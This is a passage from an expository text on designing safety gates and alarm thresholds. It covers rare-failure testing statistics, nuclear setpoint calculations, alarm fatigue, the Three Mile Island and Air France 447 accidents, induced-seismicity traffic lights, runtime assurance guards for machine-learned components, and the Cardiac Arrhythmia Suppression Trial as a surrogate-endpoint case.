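After a period of testing without a failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length without one is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief, but then the test adds little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To reach that figure after the test, the observer must already put the chance at 45.8 per cent before it.

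Evidence for that initial belief can come from the record of earlier products made in the same way. If all *n* of them met the requirement, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The developers would also have to know that the earlier products really did meet the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record and a long test together support a stronger claim than either does alone, but not dramatically stronger.

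Engineers could also combine several less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each version makes an error once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. To rule that out, engineers would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, which again means measuring an extremely rare event.

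A more practical solution is to design the system so that no single part has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protective systems had to provide any further safety required. About 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 95 per cent confidence, if the simulated demands resemble real ones.

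In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. The main doubt may then be whether the test equipment works properly and judges each result correctly. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

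### Which cases count

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and come from the same population the gate will be used on. Fifty-nine vibration readings from one healthy fan on one afternoon are not independent. They share the same bearing, floor and weather, so they are closer to one case than to 59. The same problem arises when a gate checks the signal repeatedly during one task.

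Engineers also need to test the signal on cases they didn't use to build it. A signal usually makes fewer errors on the cases it was fitted to, so its error rates on those cases understate its error rates on new ones. Overlap between the two sets can be easy to miss. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the test set of a published data set on language models also appeared in the training set.

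A test must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to the other. A larger sample does not solve this problem. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10 per cent produced a rate of 19 to 20 per cent on new tasks, although the sample of harmless cases was large enough for the calculation.

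### When the hazard has never occurred

If the hazard has never occurred, engineers can still measure the false alarm rate, but they have no real cases for measuring the detection rate. They can stage the failure in a laboratory, simulate it on a computer or study milder incidents. But they must assume that the real hazard would affect the signal in the same way, and collecting more of the same substitutes does not test that assumption. A gate can also keep real evidence scarce, because after it stops a fan, nobody can be sure whether the rotor would have broken.

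Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between how safe people judge a system to be and how confident they can be in that judgement. They also separate what a test measured, such as "the gate caught all 300 staged failures", from the useful claim people want to draw from it, such as "the gate will catch a real failure". To draw that claim from the measurement, engineers need a theory of why the staged failures resemble a real one. Bloomfield and Rushby find that evaluations of AI systems lack such theories.

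Sometimes a theory provides better evidence than any test could. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The core does not contain enough fissile material for that, and they consider this a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Engineers who install a gate before they understand the failure lack this kind of argument.

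## Choosing the threshold

Tests can establish that a signal predicts a failure, but engineers still have to choose the reading at which the gate acts. They can start with the level that causes damage and leave a margin for every error in the instrument, as nuclear engineers do. They can also weigh the consequences of false alarms against those of missed failures.

### From a safety limit to a setpoint

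The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses an industry standard for turning a danger level into the number at which a device trips. Suppose the pressure in a reactor vessel must never exceed 2,500 units, its *safety limit*. Pressure keeps rising briefly after a shutdown begins, because signals take time to travel and control rods to drop. Engineers simulate the worst accidents and find that the pressure stays below 2,500 if the shutdown begins before it passes 2,400, the *analytical limit*.

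In a real reactor, the two limits often apply to different quantities. Instruments in a pressurised-water reactor can't measure fuel temperature, for example, so engineers protect the fuel by setting limits on quantities they can measure. The NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents* make this point in draft replies to public comments, which staff wrote around 2015 and the agency never issued.

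The analytical limit does not normally allow for instrument error, according to the ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a guide from the International Society of Automation. Engineers therefore subtract the *total uncertainty* of the whole chain from sensor to trip. Suppose the random errors are 12 units from changes in room temperature, 9 from the sensor's basic accuracy and 8 from drift, the gradual change in its readings. Independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so engineers combine them by *root sum of squares*:

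√(12² + 9² + 8²) = √289 = 17

Simple addition would give 29. The sensor also reads 5 units too low whenever the pressure is high. This error is a *bias*, meaning it always shifts the reading in the same direction, so engineers add it in full rather than rely on other errors to cancel it.

Total uncertainty = 17 + 5 = 22

Limiting setpoint = 2,400 − 22 = 2,378

The device must trip at or below 2,378. When random errors share a cause, engineers add them directly because they tend to grow together. Each random error must meet the 95/95 requirement. If there is too little data for that, the standard calls for a documented upper bound instead.

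The *actual setpoint* is often lower still. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) gives an example for a small reactor design. The analytical limit is 1,047.0 psi and the total uncertainty is 31.4 psi, so the limiting setpoint is 1,015.6 psi. A further margin of 55 psi lowers the actual setpoint to 960.6 psi. One stated reason for the margin is to avoid needless trips, but a lower setpoint makes them more likely when the danger is rising pressure.

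### How often a device may trip late

A device set to exactly 2,378 will not always trip at that pressure, because its errors vary. The 17-unit allowance covers 95 per cent of the random errors, and half of the remaining 5 per cent make the device trip early, so about 2.5 per cent of trips would come after the pressure had passed 2,400.

The nuclear industry considered this too strict when the NRC proposed it in a 2014 draft guide, which the agency never finalised. Hutchins (2014), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argued in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* that a 5 per cent chance was acceptable and that the NRC had already approved a method based on it. In the invented example, allowing a 5 per cent chance would shrink the random allowance from 17 to about 14 and raise the limiting setpoint to about 2,381.

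The effect of three units grows when several sensors work together. The draft replies give the example of a system with four sensors that acts when any two of them trip. It acts late only if at least three sensors trip late. The staff informally estimate that the looser rule makes a late response about 7.85 times as likely. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance rises from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 2,100.

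### Tolerances at calibration

Technicians check the device at regular intervals by feeding it a known signal and recording where it trips. Suppose engineers choose an actual setpoint of 2,370 and let technicians leave the device within 3 units of it, the *as-left tolerance*. At the next check, technicians measure where the device trips before they adjust anything. If the trip point has moved by more than the *as-found tolerance*, they must evaluate whether the device is working properly before they return it to service.

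In this example, the as-found tolerance might be 12 units, the root sum of squares of the basic accuracy and drift errors. The tolerance leaves out the temperature error if the room is equally warm at both checks. A device left at 2,371 and found at 2,357 has moved 14 units and needs investigation, even though it now trips earlier. The NRC's 2014 draft explains that an unexpected change in either direction may mean that the device is faulty or that the engineers' calculation is wrong.

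The draft recommends a tolerance wide enough to cover 95 per cent of the changes expected in a healthy device. Technicians would then investigate 5 per cent of checks on healthy devices. A narrower tolerance would catch more faults but waste more of the technicians' time.

### The dispute over drift

According to the ISA, the industry began writing the original standard in the mid-1970s because plants had filed large numbers of event reports caused by setpoints that did not allow enough for drift. The NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* gives an average of 258 such reports a year from 1976 to 1978, or 10 per cent of all event reports.

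The NRC still judged the effect on safety to be very small, although it did not try to calculate the risk. In a serious accident, most of the measured quantities change so fast that a slightly wrong setpoint barely delays the trip. Plants also have backup sensors, but the NRC acknowledged that identical sensors in the same conditions do not drift independently. This lack of independence also weakens the earlier estimate for four sensors.

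Engineers disagree about how to extend a manufacturer's drift figure to a longer period. The NRC's 2021 guide gives the example of a sensor with a specified drift of 0.25 per cent of its range per six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. There are two ways to combine the four periods:

- **Addition:** 4 × 0.25 = 1 per cent
- **Root sum of squares:** √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 per cent

Adding the drift from each period is right if the sensor drifts steadily in one direction, for instance because a part is wearing out. Taking the root sum of squares is right if the changes in each period are independent and as likely to be up as down, so that they partly cancel. Many sensors may fall in between.

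The 2014 draft called for adding the drift from successive periods. In the unissued replies, NRC staff argued that the period in a manufacturer's specification is often arbitrary. A sensor that drifts 1 per cent a year could equally be specified at 0.5 per cent per six months. Combining the two six-month figures by root sum of squares would give only 0.71 per cent a year, almost 30 per cent too little.

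Extrapolating drift from a short period to a much longer one can greatly overstate it. The overstatement makes the setpoint safer, but it also widens the as-found tolerance, so a deteriorating sensor may pass its check. Arnholt uses root sum of squares, which assumes that drift is random. In submitted comments, Hutchins accepted addition as the preferred method but opposed banning the alternative.

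The 2021 guide describes the disagreement without recommending a method. It quotes a principle from the standard that the cautious estimate of error is the larger one for the setpoint and the smaller one for the as-found tolerance. For the sensor above, engineers with no better information could use 1 per cent for the setpoint and 0.5 per cent for the tolerance.

A plant's own calibration records can provide better information. Root sum of squares fits the sensor if the typical change doubles when the interval grows from 6 to 24 months, and addition fits if the change quadruples. Suppose the invented vessel's 8 units of drift came from combining four six-month drifts of 4 units each by root sum of squares. Adding them instead would give 16 units and lower the limiting setpoint from 2,378 to 2,373.

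### Weighing false alarms against misses

Every extra allowance moves the setpoint closer to normal operation. According to the draft replies, strict allowances could push some setpoints into the normal range, where the plant would trip unnecessarily. In the nuclear method, limiting late trips takes priority over avoiding false alarms, as long as the plant can still run.

Another method compares the two costs directly. Let C_false be the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and C_miss the extra cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability of the hazard is P, acting wastes (1 − P) × C_false on average, and not acting loses P × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

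P > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless stop of the cement works' fan costs $5,000 and a broken rotor costs $495,000. The owners should stop the fan whenever the probability that the rotor will break exceeds 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 495,000), or 1 per cent.

The sensor measures vibration, not the probability of failure, so the owners must also know how often failure follows each reading. This frequency depends on the base rate of failure and can change later, for example when developers update an AI model. The table shows invented error rates for three thresholds and the resulting cost per 100,000 cases.

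| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost if 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous | Cost if 1 case in 100 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm/s | 99% | 20% | $100.4 million | $104.0 million |
| 11 mm/s | 95% | 5% | $27.5 million | $49.5 million |
| 13 mm/s | 70% | 1% | $19.8 million | $153.5 million |

The cheapest threshold is 13 mm/s when failures are rare and 11 mm/s when they are ten times as common. At the lower base rate, 13 mm/s is cheaper even though 1.9 per cent of the alarms at 11 mm/s are real, which is above the 1 per cent break-even point. The break-even point applies to each reading, not to the average alarm. Only about 0.6 per cent of cases with readings between 11 and 13 mm/s are hazardous, so stopping the fan for them costs more than it saves.

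The owners could instead set a false alarm budget and choose the threshold that detects the most failures within it. With a budget of 5 per cent, they would choose 11 mm/s at either base rate. This method requires only a sample of harmless cases, with no estimate of costs or the base rate. It suits hazards whose cost people cannot agree on, such as deaths, and gates whose alarms go to a small team with limited time. However, the budget implies a price for each missed failure, and nobody has examined whether that price is reasonable. When failures are rare, the 5 per cent budget costs the fan's owners $7.6 million more than the cheapest threshold.

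### False alarms over repeated checks

A budget must also state what it covers. If a gate checks the signal several times during one task, each check is another chance of a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of *p* per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even a tiny rate adds up when a gate runs continuously. A trip that checks a healthy fan every second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping it each day.

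Successive readings from one machine are usually similar, so the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is likely to be below the 40 per cent expected from independent readings. If all ten readings were identical, it would stay at 5 per cent. Designers who do not know how closely the readings are related can divide the 5 per cent budget by the number of checks. A limit of 0.5 per cent per check keeps the total for ten checks at or below 5 per cent, however the readings are related. Each check then detects fewer hazards, but the gate has several chances to catch a hazard that lasts.

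Designers can also make the gate wait until the signal has stayed past the threshold for some time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. A delay of just over 30 seconds would have prevented most of them. But staff would have learned of real emergencies that much later, and some of the prevented alarms may have been real.

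### Alarm fatigue

Some gates alert a person instead of acting automatically. If most of the alerts are false alarms, people may respond slowly or stop responding, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) collected monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the monitors at 77 beds recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in a month. Nurse scientists found that 88.8 per cent of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they reviewed were false. The share of real alarms ranged from 3.3 per cent for one type of slow rhythm to 68.7 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood.

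*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms. Before the nurses received a training manual, they responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms, meaning that they checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others, or responded late. With the manual, the effective share rose to 46.9 per cent. These figures do not prove that false alarms caused the poor responses, since nurses also have other work. But alarms take up 35 per cent of an intensive care nurse's working hours, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of earlier research.

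A threshold that detects more emergencies can protect fewer patients if it triggers so many alarms that nurses respond effectively to a smaller share of them. Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies, but nurses respond effectively to only 47 per cent of its alarms, real or false. About 45 per cent of emergencies then get an effective response. If a less sensitive monitor detects only 80 per cent of emergencies, but its alarms are rare enough for nurses to respond effectively to 90 per cent of them, 72 per cent of emergencies get an effective response.

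Checking a second signal can sometimes remove false alarms with less loss of detection. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier algorithm that checked heart rhythm alarms against the patient's blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7 per cent of the false alarms. It suppressed no real alarms except for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, for which it suppressed 9.4 per cent of the real alarms.

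## From the sensor to the protective action

A well-chosen threshold does not protect anyone if the reading is wrong, missing or too late. The cement works' trip at 11 mm/s fails if the sensor has come loose from the bearing housing, if someone has cut its cable, or if the switch that should stop the motor has jammed. A setpoint's allowance for instrument error covers slightly inaccurate readings, but not a sensor that is measuring the wrong thing.

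### Three Mile Island: the command and the valve

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and shut the reactor down. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

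A light on the control panel indicated that the power used to open the valve was off. It showed the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists this among the causes of the accident and calls such a signal "not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

The operators relied on a second proxy. The NRC notes that no instrument showed how much water covered the core, so they judged this from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. A high level there normally meant plenty of water over the core. But as pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil and the steam pushed water into the tank, so the level there rose while the core was being uncovered.

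Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response to the falling pressure. But the operators had learned in training not to let the cooling system fill completely, because that would make its pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators stopped one and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the pumps running, the accident would probably have been minor.

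Other readings pointed to the open valve. One emergency procedure treated 200 °F (93 °C) in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that it was open, and the pipe reached 285 °F (141 °C). But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the temperature there was often close to 200 °F. The shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. About 100 alarms also went off within minutes, which made it harder to pick out the important ones.

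The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Water equal to more than a third of the cooling system's capacity had escaped in the first 100 minutes, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core's height may have been uncovered. The NRC later required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. A switch on the valve's stem can detect its position, and a flow meter in the drain pipe can detect escaping water. The fan's owners could likewise check that the rotor is slowing down after a trip, instead of relying on a light that shows the stop command.

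### Air France 447: a warning that stopped in the stall

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, traces the crash to a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep.

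The A330's flight computers normally keep the angle of attack below the stall angle, even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. To do this, they need reliable airspeeds, which they get from three probes. They use the middle value and reject any probe that differs too much from the other two. This works well if one probe fails. On Flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked all three within a short time, so the probes did not fail independently.

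The computers detected the inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and switched to *alternate law*, a simpler mode without stall protection. The crew received no message about the inconsistency. The pilot flying raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft climbed beyond the conditions in which it could keep flying normally.

In alternate law, an audible stall warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold. To prevent false alarms, the designers had made the system reject the angle readings when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work properly. During the stall, the angle reached about 40 degrees, and the measured speeds sometimes fell below 60 knots. The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled.

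Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. BEA found that he appears to have responded at least twice by raising the nose, which made the warning stop.

This fault probably did not determine the outcome. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the crew recognising the stall. BEA judged that it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. It also found that pilots on earlier flights had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, because turbulence at cruising altitude can set them off briefly. BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

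The 60-knot rule worked as its designers intended. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Flight 447 and Three Mile Island among "system failures". These often arise when parts that meet their specifications interact in unanticipated ways, though sometimes a faulty part, such as a stuck valve, starts the sequence.

The courts took much longer to decide who was responsible. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, three years after a lower court acquitted them. Airbus said it would appeal. According to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for not training its pilots to handle iced probes.

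### What a missing reading should mean

A gate *fails closed* if it stops the process when it cannot get a valid reading, and *fails open* if it lets the process continue. These terms mean something different for valves. A valve that fails open lets fluid through, which is safe if the fluid is cooling water and dangerous if it is escaping from a reactor.

Designers sometimes make a gate fail open by accident. If a cut cable on the fan's sensor gives a reading of 0 mm/s, the trip responds as if the fan were running perfectly smoothly. Many industrial sensors avoid this by sending a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 milliamps represents a reading of zero. A current of 0 then means that the cable or the sensor has failed. Reactor designers use a similar principle when they hold control rods up with electromagnets, so that a power cut drops the rods into the core.

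Failing closed is a good choice when stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers need another way to handle missing readings.

The cost comparison used for thresholds can also help decide what the gate should do when a sensor drops out. Stopping the fan was cheaper whenever the chance of a break exceeded 1 per cent. Suppose the owners' records show that 1 in 50 sensor dropouts came from a rotor shaking so violently that it damaged the sensor. The chance of a break after a dropout is then 2 per cent, and the gate should stop the fan. If the figure were 1 in 1,000, the owners could keep the fan running while someone repaired the sensor.

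This calculation matters most when the hazard itself makes readings disappear, as it did on Flight 447. One remedy is to latch the alarm, which keeps it active until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed. A latched stall warning would have continued through the gaps in the readings. But if a faulty reading had set it off, it would also have continued until the sensors recovered, and pilots might have trusted it even less.

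With several sensors, designers must also decide how a missing one affects the vote. Suppose the fan has three sensors, each with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the trip acts when two of them exceed the threshold. If their errors are independent, the rates for the whole gate are:

| State of the sensors | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
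| All three work | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| One is missing and counts as a vote to stop | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| One is missing and counts as a vote to continue | 90.3% | 0.3% |

These figures are far too optimistic if the sensors tend to fail together. Using sensors from different manufacturers can reduce that risk. After the crash, the European regulator banned one model of speed probe from the A330 and allowed at most one probe of a related model among the three on each aircraft. Air France replaced two of the three probes on each aircraft with another manufacturer's in August 2009 and the third by February 2010. Each aircraft then had three probes from one manufacturer again, and depended on the new probes working better in ice.

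### Earthquakes after the pumps stop

A gate can act at once on a correct reading and still fail because the action takes effect too slowly. This is a particular problem in *enhanced geothermal systems*, which extract heat from deep rock. Operators pump in water at high pressure to open paths through the rock, often by making small existing fractures slip. *Managing Induced Seismicity Risks From Enhanced Geothermal Systems* (Zhou, Lanza and colleagues, 2024) describes some earthquakes as inevitable. Operators try to keep them too small for anyone to feel.

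Many projects use a "traffic light" rule based on the size of recent earthquakes. In an interview published by Stanford University, the geophysicist William Ellsworth explains that operators continue while earthquakes are small (green), adjust the work if they grow, and stop, at least temporarily, if they become too large (red). The main protective action is to stop pumping.

But water pressure remains in the rock for a time after the pumps stop, and it can keep spreading towards a fault. Earlier slips can also leave stress concentrated at the edge of the affected area. At Basel in Switzerland in 2006, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck after injection had stopped, and the project ended.

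A much larger earthquake struck Pohang in South Korea on 15 November 2017. *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)* (Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues, 2019) links it to the city's geothermal project. Zhou and colleagues report one death, dozens of people in hospital, damage to 57,000 structures and about $300 million in economic impact.

Pohang had a traffic light system too. During one round of injection in August 2017, operators pumped 1,756 cubic metres of water into a well on a schedule designed to limit earthquakes. They detected 52 small ones, the largest of magnitude 1.9, which was below their limit. They then let slightly more water than they had injected flow back out over about a month. Injection at the site ended in September, and the magnitude 5.5 earthquake came 58 days later. In one computer model, the pressure reached the fault only after the pumping had stopped.

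### Redesigned traffic lights

One response is to set the red light well below the earthquake size that people want to avoid. In a quarter of recorded cases of hydraulic fracturing for gas, which also injects water under pressure, the largest earthquake came after injection ended and exceeded the earlier maximum by up to 1.6 magnitude units. Sudden jumps during injection were mostly smaller than 2 units. An operator who wants to avoid a magnitude 2.5 earthquake may therefore have to stop at 0.5, a hundredfold difference in measured ground motion.

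The British government set its red light at magnitude 0.5 after fracturing at one well caused a magnitude 2.3 earthquake in 2011. *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* takes a more explicit approach, treating the red light as the last possible point to stop before the risk becomes unacceptable and simulating the earthquakes that could follow. It then considers nuisance, damage, and a person's risk of dying in a collapsing building. Similar simulations for a shale region in the United States gave red lights ranging from magnitude 2.0 to 5.0, with lower limits where more people live.

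How well even a low red light works depends on how long the rock keeps reacting after operators act, which can vary within a single project. *Modeling Utah FORGE 2022 EGS Hydraulic Stimulations* (2026) compares two injections at a research site in Utah. When operators reduced the flow of thin, water-based fluid, the small earthquakes slowed immediately. With a thicker gel, the fracture seems to have kept growing after the pumps stopped. A delay measured with one fluid may therefore be a poor guide to the delay with another.

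Across a whole region, a protective action can take longer to work. In March 2015, Oklahoma's regulator ordered operators to reduce the wastewater they were injecting underground in part of the state. *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes* (2026) cites research showing that earthquake rates took some time to fall after the reduction, partly because pressure spreads slowly through rock. A regulator who checked the results too early could have concluded that the order had failed.

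Researchers also want operators to forecast the risk as a project continues instead of reacting only to the latest earthquake. In *Value at Induced Risk*, Langenbruch, Ellsworth and colleagues estimate that the Pohang project had a 2 per cent chance of causing losses of at least $140 million, including a 1 per cent chance of at least $3.2 billion. These figures imply an average loss of at least $33 million. Langenbruch and colleagues argue that the operators could have identified the high risk during the nearly two years of injections. But this estimate is retrospective, and a method that recognises a known disaster may perform worse on a new project.

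These forecasting systems, called adaptive traffic lights, are still under development. The Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity and Next-Generation Geothermal* (2026), a fact sheet from an environmental advocacy group, says that their accuracy needs to improve. It also recommends that regulators require earthquake protocols and that developers map the geology early to avoid risky sites. Zhou and colleagues list several projects that kept earthquake risk acceptable, including projects in Helsinki and Utah. Those results are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the success came from the traffic lights and how much from safer rock.

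### Falling back on a simpler controller

Some systems need to keep operating after a gate fires. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks a complex controller and switches control to a simpler, better-understood one before the system leaves its safe region. This lets engineers use a complex controller they don't fully trust.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for general-purpose AI models and favour the same approach for other machine-learned components. They say engineers should assume that these components will sometimes fail, and should provide backups as well as guards. The safety of the whole system then depends mainly on these simpler parts, which engineers can test and analyse more thoroughly.

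The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned program steers a warehouse truck at 4 metres per second, and the backup simply brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If detection and switching take half a second, the truck needs this distance to stop:

(4 × 0.5) + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 + 4 = 6 metres

If the distance sensor can overestimate by half a metre, the monitor must switch to the backup when an obstacle appears to be 6.5 metres away. The backup also has its own validated range. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the stopping distance rises to 10 metres, so the same threshold is too short.

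A truck's monitor can use a simple distance sensor, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to detect other vehicles. If the guard uses the same camera and the same trained network as the main controller, both can miss the same pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different methods for the two and backing up the guard with successively simpler systems, the last of which needs no machine learning.

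They contrast this with making the learned component trustworthy through careful training and testing. They see value in both approaches and expect real systems to combine them. The more a guard relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings, the more its safety case also depends on evidence about that learned component.

Sometimes the backup is a person, as in cars that monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. When the A330's speed readings failed, the pilots had to take over a difficult task from its computers. The BEA found that the aircraft's safety case relied on pilots regaining control and quickly identifying the problem. But neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

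## When the signal improves and the danger does not

For the cement works' 11 mm/s trip to work, high vibration only has to predict a broken rotor. But if the owners tire of the stoppages and pay a contractor to reduce the vibration, this protects them only if the vibration helps break the rotor.

Vibration may be a cause of the hazard. If it wears out the bearing, and a worn bearing lets the rotor break, then cleaning the dust off the blades lowers both the vibration reading and the danger.

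Vibration and break-up may instead be *common effects* of a crack in the shaft. If the contractor bolts a brace to the bearing housing, the housing shakes less, but the crack grows as before. The trip also becomes less reliable, because the rotor may now break at a reading of 6 mm/s.

The repair could also have a *side effect*. Suppose the contractor welds balance weights to the rotor. The fan now runs smoothly, but heat from the welding has weakened the metal, so the rotor is more likely to break than before.

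The clearest evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where researchers can assign a treatment at random and count deaths. Many trials use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour size for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

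### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) put the risk of cardiac death at almost four times the normal level in people with such rhythm disturbances. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would also prevent deaths.

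Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on sale in the United States for more serious rhythm problems. Doctors also gave them to patients with harmless-looking extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up a trial to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the registry record, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400 patients. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* lists the entry rules. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and averaged at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Their hearts also pumped weakly, with an ejection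 fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) below 55 per cent for patients within 90 days of the attack and below 40 per cent for the others.

Each patient first tried the drugs openly, while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. Only these patients, whose signal a drug could improve, went on to the main trial. The investigators randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

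The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of treatment. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, which include patients who joined after the first count.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary count: patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
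| Final count: patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

In April 1989 the trial's safety monitoring board saw the interim results, and the investigators stopped both drugs. In the final results, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them.

Fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and new heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so these milder events gave no warning of the danger. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), the manufacturers' earlier databases covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of it either. Some people die after a heart attack whatever they take, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell which deaths a drug has caused.

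The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and this second phase also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

When the investigators published the final results for the first two drugs, they still did not know why the patients had died. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) describe the likely mechanism in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed impulse can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. They also argue that most patients in the trial had weak hearts and many probably still had poor blood flow, so doctors have applied the result too widely. Flecainide remains an established treatment for atrial fibrillation in people without structural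 heart disease.

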